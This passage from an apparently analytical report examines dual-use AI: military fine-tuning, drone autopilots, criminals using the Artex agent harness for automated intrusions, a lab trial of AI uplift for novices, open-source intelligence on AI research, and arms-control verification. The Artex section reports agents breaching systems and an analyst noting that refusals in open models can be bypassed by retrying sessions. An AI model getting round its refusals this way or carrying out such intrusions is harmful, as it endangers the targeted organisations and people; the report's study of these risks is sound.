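The same experts warned that V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations by defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce on a network under stress. The evaluations also covered too few cases for statistical confidence. An officer has time to correct a clumsy translation but may have none to correct a faulty target assignment. Adapting a model for combat therefore requires far more testing than adapting it for office work, and a military that downloads the weights still has to do that testing.

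### Open-source software in drones

Many of the small drones used in the war in Ukraine, and much of their software, derive from hobby aircraft. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. The technology site 404 Media reported the next day that footage from the operation showed ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's founders, publicly recognised the software. The project's code of conduct asks developers not to knowingly help with weapons, but the licence lets anyone use the software.

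The video and the founder's recognition make this case unusually well documented, but it involves open-source software more than AI. ArduPilot keeps an aircraft stable and on course by following rules that engineers wrote, and does not need a trained model.

Image recognition depends on trained models, and developers have released good ones free of charge for years. Joseph Redmon, the lead developer of YOLO, an early and very popular model, gave up computer-vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. By then YOLO was circulating widely, and other people have continued to release new versions.

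Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian developers take publicly available models and train them further on data from the front. Bondar estimated that drones able to guide themselves hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones under manual control. The estimate comes from the field, without controlled tests, and covers self-guidance in general, so it cannot separate the effect of public software from that of Ukraine's own images, engineers and hardware.

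Ukraine's battlefield images may be the scarcest of these. A model trained on holiday photographs and street scenes will recognise a lorry in daylight, but its training data will include few images of armoured vehicles under camouflage netting, taken with a cheap, shaking camera. An army at war collects such images constantly, while a small group elsewhere would struggle to get them.

The need for physical parts also limits these adaptations, though less than export rules might suggest. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, contained an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. Russia had obtained it despite sanctions. Drones also wear out or explode, so an army must keep building them. Ukraine made more than a million in 2024, which required factories, suppliers and money that downloaded software could not replace.

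### Criminal use of open models

Hackers need much less besides software, because their tools and targets are both computers. In August 2026 a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released Artex, a free harness for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The user connects a language model and describes a goal in words, and AI agents then carry out most of the test.

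By November criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex against government agencies and companies in many countries. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and people with minimal technical expertise could attack several targets at once, according to an FBI alert described in Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). Attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the same alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

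The developer said malicious users had abused Artex, denied responsibility for their crimes and deleted the original in October. But others had already copied it, and the FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition still in circulation. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Legitimate testers may run some of these, and many other installations sit behind firewalls where a scan cannot find them, so the figure does not measure the number of attackers.

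On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost to harnesses combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC named five tools besides Artex. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) also called Artex one example of a broader shift.

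The evidence that attackers favour open models is fairly strong. Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attacker-controlled installations that the FBI analysed. The bureau said this was because they were capable and cheap, and would help with anything that the user presented as penetration testing. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that safeguards in older open models were easy to overcome, and that if a model refused, a hacker could start a new session and try again. Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

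Attackers may not have needed open weights. Artex also works with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepSeek sells cheap online access to its models, so an attacker can use them without downloading anything. If every developer had withheld its weights, attackers would probably have paid more and lost accounts more often, but some would have continued through resellers. The free harness may have helped attackers as much as the free models did.

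These attacks have also been less sophisticated than their speed suggests. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents make so many attempts that defenders can easily detect them, although later tools may be stealthier. A run of outages hit American companies and agencies in the same week as the FBI's first alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) states that no evidence links them to Artex. So far public AI has mostly helped attackers find neglected systems faster and try more of them.

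### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A hacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little loss and learn from each error message. Laboratory biology is slower and depends on tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI could make up for missing experience. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

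Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together modelled how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in research. The participants received only safety training and four hours of training on using AI, and had to find their own methods. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

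Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

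The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose afterwards. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress without helping many more of them finish.

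Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences when they had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Others came from the nature of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle equipment. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping declined over the eight weeks.

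By December 2026 the trial is a poor guide to the quality of AI advice. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model available to participants, came out partway through the trial. At Mozilla's estimated rate of improvement, the length of task that models can handle has since grown about sevenfold. Task length does not measure laboratory skill, but newer models should make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that already make fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People have also become more practised at using AI.

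The finding about physical work has held up better, since a better text model still cannot do laboratory work itself. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. A novice acting alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete each stage using the product of the previous one. Automated laboratories and better visual guidance could make physical work less of an obstacle, but measuring their effect would require a new trial.

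The participants used closed models, but open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025. An open-weight model has no outside safety filter unless the person running it adds one, so developers can probably no longer keep novices from getting whatever help the mid-2025 models could give.

### What each use needs besides software

| Use | What public software supplies | What the user must add |
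|---|---|---|
| Translating, drafting and sorting documents | Nearly everything | A computer and the documents |
| Breaking into neglected systems | Nearly everything | Model access and a badly maintained target |
| Specialist military analysis | A general model and training code | Military data, chips and expert testing |
| Self-guiding drones | Autopilot and basic image recognition | Battlefield images, parts, explosives and factories |
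| Laboratory biology | Instructions and advice | Materials, equipment and practised hands |

Office work and simple hacking come closest to needing only public software, and their results are also quick to check. A hacker knows at once whether a login worked, and a translator can spot a bad sentence. An army that wants a model to recommend targets has no such easy check, so before it can trust the answers it needs experts, exercises and secret data, which cost more than fine-tuning the model.

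One person can attack one company with a free tool and a few dollars' worth of model time, but a campaign against thousands of organisations takes a great deal of computing. According to Greig, Amazon's investigators found groups that stole the computing they needed. These groups used Artex to steal credentials for AI services, then used the stolen access to find more credentials.

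## What intelligence services can and cannot learn from open research

Translators, hackers and armies use the same public software, so a foreign intelligence service learns little from knowing which model someone has downloaded. Analysts learn more from the people and institutions around the research. Papers, grant records and purchasing notices are cheap to collect and legal to read, and they are most useful when the people who wrote them had no reason to hide anything.

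### What analysts look for

Analysts often begin by listing everyone who has published on a subject and recording who writes with whom. Nuclear inspectors have tried using "link analysis" software to draw these connections as a network from bibliographic databases and patents. A new connection can matter more than a new result. If a university specialist in underwater sound starts publishing with a naval institute, the navy has probably taken an interest in that work.

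The important people in AI are few enough for intelligence services to track. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

An author's employer can matter more to an analyst than the method. A good student could have built ChatBIT, and the paper describing it attracted attention mainly because its authors had ties to the Chinese army. Many papers also name the funder, and an analyst can use a grant number to find the programme behind the work and other projects in it.

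Analysts also watch for researchers who suddenly change subject or stop publishing. A physicist who published six papers a year and then stopped may have joined a secret project, but may also have moved to industry, fallen ill or become head of a department. Because one such clue proves very little, analysts look for several that support the same conclusion, such as a change of subject followed by a military grant and an order for unusual equipment.

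Open-weight models are an even better source, because a government can download a rival's model and test it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test covered only the model DeepSeek had chosen to release, so CAISI could not tell from it what the company was still working on.

### A worked example from Chinese military purchasing

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases online. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

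The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick the AI-related requests out of a larger collection. A model then translated each document into English and extracted the main facts about the project. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

Many of the requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counteract American satellites. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggested to the researchers that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. Its officers described sensitive needs in surprising detail, probably because they wanted bids from commercial companies that had never worked with the military.

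In an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found 1,560 contract winners in 2,857 award notices from the same two years. They then researched the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies and military-linked institutes, but close to three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Most of those companies were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers.

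The notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. Between May and December of 2023 the PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards, and in the same months of 2024 it published 1,249, a fifth more. (The study gives the increase as 16%, but its own numbers work out at 20%.)

These findings about a secretive army are useful, and the researchers obtained them without spies. But the notices cover a tiny part of Chinese military spending, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. They exclude classified contracts, and Probasco and her colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests. An analyst can use the notices to identify things the PLA wants, but can't rule something out because it is missing from them.

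### Why a public method reveals little about intent

According to the notice that McFaul and Bresnick found, the cyber training range that the PLA wanted in Anhui province was to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Those terms help show what the range was for, but the model's name doesn't, because offices all over the world use DeepSeek. Even "penetration" is somewhat ambiguous, since defenders also run penetration tests.

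Research papers seldom state their purpose plainly. A method for spotting small objects on a rough sea might help a coastguard find survivors or a navy find periscopes. A paper on dividing a field among a group of drones could serve farmers or artillery officers. The equations would be the same for either use, and the test images might be too. The authors themselves may not know who will use the work.

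Published research may also leave out a small detail that matters. In 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon turned out to be suitable. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and the Columbia administrator George Pegram got a reluctant Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists did their own experiments later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

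Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though this is hard to know because the German project had other problems. Still, a German physicist could not have found the figure in any American paper on fission, and an American analyst could not have seen the mistake by reading German papers.

AI research has similar details, such as the fixes that the ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers needed to get good results from DeepSeek's published algorithm. If they had not published the fixes, a foreign analyst would have seen a group using a well-known algorithm and would have had no reason to expect unusual results.

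Such details can also come from experiments too small to notice. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, which satellites will not find, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate all such clusters. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and testing them at full scale takes far more chips. A secret group that wanted to build a leading model would therefore eventually have to do something more visible.

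### Iraq's calutrons

Analysts can also overlook a method because it is old and well known. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means increasing the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The programme relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, which had been described in the open literature for decades. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely dropped it because others were cheaper.

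The machine, called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them through a voltage and sends them into a magnetic field, which bends their path into a circle. The radius of the circle is

r = √(2mV ÷ q) ÷ B

where m is the atom's mass, V the voltage, q the charge and B the strength of the field. Lighter atoms turn in a tighter circle. The square root of 235 ÷ 238 is 0.9937, so the circle for uranium-235 is about 0.6% smaller than the one for uranium-238. Iraq's larger machines had a radius of 1.2 metres. After half a turn the two kinds of atom landed about 15 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them.

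Each machine collects very little enriched uranium, so a bomb programme needs a great many of them, along with large magnets and a lot of electricity. Foreign experts mostly assumed that nobody would choose such a wasteful process when gas centrifuges existed, and looked mainly for signs of other methods. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

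An Iraqi defector and international inspectors exposed the calutrons. The defector described the programme in 1991, and on 28 June the inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme nine days later. Public knowledge of the method did help at this stage, by letting experts recognise the parts in the photographs.

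Davis wrote that AI greatly improves the search for needles in haystacks, "as long as you know what you are looking for". In the 1980s few people were looking for calutrons. An analyst who follows only the newest AI methods could make the same mistake, since a state short of advanced chips might get what it needs from an older model, given enough time.

### How nuclear inspectors use scientific literature

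The inspectors at Falluja came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until then the agency had mainly audited the material that governments declared. In Iraq it had regularly inspected declared material but missed undeclared material. Partly in response, the agency approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which states declare much more about their nuclear activities. It also set up a centre for collecting open sources.

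*Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) describes how the agency collected and used open information. Each day software filtered thousands of items, and analysts reviewed hundreds of them. They stored useful items in a library arranged by the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining to waste. They also compiled more than 100 "state files" a year, each covering a country's politics and economy as well as its science. The agency paid for subscriptions to scientific databases because ordinary search engines reached only a small fraction of what it needed.

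Scientific papers are especially useful for checking states' declarations about research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors have no such material to measure, but the scientists may have published their work. For example, if a state declared no work on separating isotopes with lasers but its university physicists had published papers on it, the International Atomic Energy Agency could ask about that research. It would then compare the papers with satellite images, environmental samples, inspection reports and the state's own accounts. Analysts also use papers to plan visits and decide what inspectors should look for.

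The system has weaknesses that better software can only partly remedy. In 2009 the agency struggled with the number of languages, the uneven reliability of its sources and a shortage of translators. Barletta and colleagues also warn that finding no evidence of a secret programme in a state's publications does not necessarily mean that none exists. The state may have told its scientists not to publish.

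Scher thinks the IAEA's practice "can cleanly adapt to monitoring public AI research", and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use in AI verification. Collecting papers would be easy, although some governments would regard even reading them as spying. The IAEA also relies on physical evidence, and AI research leaves little of it apart from chips and data centres. Reading papers would mainly catch people who broke the rules and published anyway, perhaps out of conviction. Finding a covert project would depend more on whistleblowers and other kinds of intelligence.

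### The growing volume of papers

Many AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a free website for papers that have usually not yet been through a journal's review. It also covers physics, mathematics and several other fields. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster and easier.

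On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it worked out how to handle the rising number of submissions. It received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit was probably never going to reduce the total by much, because few researchers finish more than two papers a month. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

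Sorting October's papers by subject, at five minutes each, would take 3,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 22 people. An intelligence service can spare that many, and most of the papers have nothing to do with AI or weapons. Judging whether a paper's method works is harder. It takes an expert several hours, or sometimes days if the expert has to repeat the experiment, and some of that time goes to weak papers that sound important.

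Researchers can publish a paper without seeing how others might use it. Weart describes a June 1940 paper in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported producing a new element, neptunium, from uranium. They had completed the essential first step towards making plutonium for a bomb but had not seen the connection with fission, so a search for papers about weapons would not have found theirs.

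### When publication stops

Governments and companies can make analysts' work harder by publishing less research. This deprives rivals of a source of information, though they may notice its absence.

The best-known example is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who helped discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium without an outside trigger, in 1940. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across some recent foreign journals that no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build its own.

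Flyorov was right about the American bomb programme, although fission papers had gone missing from the journals for a slightly different reason. In the summer of 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. The government took no part in this, and the United States had barely begun to work on a bomb. A reader who noticed the gap in late 1940 and inferred a huge weapons programme would have been wrong, but by the time Flyorov wrote, the Americans were preparing one.

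Moscow had been warned before the letter arrived. Soviet intelligence sources had reported on the British and American effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*. The silence in the journals was useful supporting evidence that someone with no access to secrets could see. But Soviet spies had to find out how far the Americans had got and which design they preferred, because the silence could not show either.

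How much an analyst should read into silence depends on how common silence is. The arithmetic is simple:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a secret project ÷ chance of silence without one)

When a leading AI laboratory stops publishing on a subject, the most likely explanation is commercial. An analyst might think there is a 20% chance that a laboratory is working on a secret military project, and that such a project would stop it publishing nine times out of ten. If only one in ten ordinary laboratories ever stopped publishing, the laboratory's silence should raise the analyst's estimate to 69%. If six in ten did, the estimate should rise only to 27%. These numbers are invented, but AI has been moving towards the second case as companies delay or withhold more of their work.

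In March 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and some statistical collections from 1 April, citing new Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Dissertations are a serious loss to analysts, because students often describe their equipment, methods and failures at much greater length than journals allow. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt broader restrictions that also affected company records.

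Foreign analysts had thus shown Chinese officials which public records were revealing. Something similar may have happened with the purchasing notices, since Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer online, though they do not say why. Because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, the researchers quote from them without identifying them and invite readers to get in touch with questions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the quotations, so when records disappear, research already done is also weakened.

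These restrictions also have drawbacks for China. Foreign scientists who cannot read a dissertation cannot cite, correct or build on it. A state that hides harmless records along with sensitive ones also gives suspicious neighbours more reason to assume the worst.

### What AI adds to the analysis

AI tools help most with handling large amounts of material. In 2009 the IAEA could translate only as many articles as its staff had time for. For the 2026 CSET study, a language model translated more than 9,000 documents, and the researchers spent their time on the important ones. McFaul and colleagues also had people label some of the contracts by hand to check the model's labels.

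AI can also find papers that IAEA analysts' keyword searches would miss because the papers use different terms. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle. The agency also wants software that measures how similar two pieces of research are, which could help analysts spot a new line of work or notice that scientists in two countries were working on the same problem.

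Language models sometimes invent facts, which is a serious fault in a report that might accuse a country of cheating. Parada and colleagues suggest retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the agency's own library and gives them to the model along with the analyst's question. The analyst can then see which passages the answer drew on. The technique reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and it works only as well as the library and the search.

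The same technology makes it easier to put false material into that library. Parada and colleagues quote an IAEA warning that people could use generative AI to create fake information in open sources, and add that a state might forge satellite images to hide its own activities or incriminate another country. Scientific literature is also at risk, according to *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper written for an IAEA symposium. A government could publish convincing papers that led rivals towards a useless method, or that made a successful laboratory look stuck. Forging such papers once required real experts, but now a few people could produce hundreds.

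The PLA wants similar tools. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would collect news, social media posts and business data, and use them to predict unrest and political tension. They worry that such systems could make crises harder to manage. An American official who makes a carefully worded public statement expects Chinese officials to read it, and might choose different words if software were going to summarise it first.

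In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security, working with the Department of Energy, CAISI and White House staff. It also told the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far the United States and its rivals had adopted AI in their armed forces and security services. CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results.

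The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee's tasks include assessing how rival countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The public can judge only part of the response, because what the intelligence agencies have collected is secret. CAISI has published its comparisons of Chinese and American models, but this work depends on Chinese companies continuing to release or sell their models. If Davis is right, better software will help the agencies sort what they collect, but they will still have to judge a rival's plans from incomplete and sometimes unreliable information.

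## Why dual-use software is hard to put under arms control

An arms control agreement can give governments information they could not get from papers, purchasing notices or satellites, because each side agrees to let the other inspect it. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see how to defeat it in a war. The problem is worse for software than for most weapons. Military and civilian programs look alike, so inspectors have to examine them closely. The same programs also run in so many places that a close inspection can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

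### The trade-off between transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, described this transparency-security trade-off in a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if:

access needed to catch serious cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely give

Nobody can put exact numbers on either quantity, but the comparison helps explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail.

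Satellites avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy. A state that already photographs its rival's bases learns nothing extra by using the same pictures to check a treaty. Inspectors on the ground do learn more. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of an inspector who visits a naval base to look at a battleship. The host has to worry about what else the inspector might see, and even about the dust on the inspector's shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, which both governments quietly accepted.

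A state hosting inspectors can cover sensitive equipment or restrict where they walk, but these measures don't help when the information that proves compliance is itself secret. For example, to show that it keeps a banned weapon off its bases, a state may have to reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets.

### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make this trade-off hardest to manage. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have signed treaties on missiles, warships and nuclear material, so the label "dual-use" does not explain why an agreement fails. Vaynman and Volpe replaced it with two scales.

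Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether engineers develop them separately, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. If distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to catch cheating.

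Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. It rises as the technology takes on more jobs and as each extra unit gets cheaper. High integration limits how much access a state can safely give inspectors, because those who come to check one thing will see many others. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones, for instance, might also learn trade secrets about its power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

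The two scales give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Agreements with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites, biotechnology) |

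Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone. The only agreement they found among those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Long-range rockets show how arms control can become easier when military and civilian versions of a technology are easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept many of their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, so American intelligence could tell the two apart. The United States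 stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

The first satellites did only a few jobs, but by the 1970s armies and businesses used them widely, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

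Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. States accept this because inspectors learn little about their other forces from a nuclear plant. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no fears about the rest of the country's defences.

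The missile and satellite cases are the strongest evidence for the theory, because the same two rivals reached different results as the technology changed. But other things changed too. Spy satellites improved in the same years that missiles moved into silos, and relations between the superpowers worsened at the end of the 1970s. There are also only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified each one themselves. AI was not among the 24 technologies, so their view that military AI will fall in the dead zone is a forecast based on the others.

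### Where AI falls on the two scales

"AI" covers both a building full of chips and a file inside a missile, and these present different problems for an inspector.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy, even from a satellite | Very narrow |
| Biotechnology | Hard, since one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon | Very wide in civilian life |
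| AI training cluster | Easy to find the building, hard to tell what it is working on | Wide in both civilian and military life |
| Software of an autonomous weapon | Hard, since the code is invisible from outside | Potentially very wide |

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places a training cluster between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is hard to hide because it contains thousands of chips and needs a great deal of power and cooling. But the same machines may serve a chatbot company, a university and an intelligence agency. Inspectors who examined the work closely could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. A treaty could reduce the need for such close inspection by limiting the amount of computing regardless of its purpose, if that amount remained a good guide to the resulting model's capabilities.

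Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are harder to classify. Many military drones look just like civilian ones. Even with plainly armed drones, a treaty might require inspectors to tell whether a drone waits for a human to approve each attack. As Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. Inspectors may be able to see its cameras but not the program that interprets their images. Showing them the program could help a rival fool every weapon that uses it.

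### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

New technology can help inspectors see more, which might seem to make agreements easier. Vaynman argued in 2021 that the result depends on how a technology affects three things:

- **Monitoring without permission.** Cheap satellites let states check more from outside, so they need fewer inspections.
- **Demonstrable control.** A state will allow more monitoring if it can confirm what its rival has recorded. The host can fix a camera's direction and resolution, but it cannot control what a human inspector remembers.
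- **Concealment.** Better ways to hide banned weapons make agreements harder, while better ways to hide unrelated secrets make them easier. The same technology often does both.

Vaynman expected, by these criteria, that small satellites would make agreements more likely. Drones could help a state look from outside, but few states would let a rival's drones fly over their territory, because it would be hard to prove that the drones had recorded only what the treaty allowed. Vaynman expected AI to make agreements less likely overall. It would speed up the analysis of satellite pictures, but an inspected state could no longer judge which details were safe to reveal. The inspecting state could explain how its software worked, but that would expose its own secrets.

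Vaynman also expected AI to help cheaters, partly because small changes to an image could fool the recognition software of the time. Researchers had, for example, made a computer misread a street sign by putting stickers on it. AI has improved much since then, so its unreliability is probably a smaller obstacle now. The fear of what it could infer from harmless-looking data has also become more reasonable.

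Daley develops that fear into a feedback loop. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare their largest training runs and provide records of how they use their chips. Even a series of plain statements that a company had complied might reveal how often it ran experiments. A rival could combine those statements with satellite images, hiring notices and published papers to estimate when the next model would appear. It could also store the data and analyse it again later with better software. The loop then works like this:

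1. The inspected state fears such inferences and provides less data.
2. The other state has less evidence and becomes less certain that the first is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the original fear.

Better analysis can therefore make an agreement impossible. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, that inspectors need access of at least 6 and the inspected state can safely allow up to 7, so the two sides can agree. New software then lets the inspectors do the same job with access of 5. But it also reveals so many more secrets that the state can now safely allow only 4, which is too little for the inspectors.

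The demand for stricter checks is partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much doubt that government would accept. Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could hide a test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity, which was possible in principle, though people disagreed about how practical it was. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

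Daley's loop is plausible, but it is an argument from history and logic, and nobody has yet observed it in an AI agreement. It should be strongest for data that a state hands over under a treaty. By contrast, satellite pictures exist with or without a treaty, and better analysis of them reduces the need for inspections. The balance between these two effects will vary between agreements.

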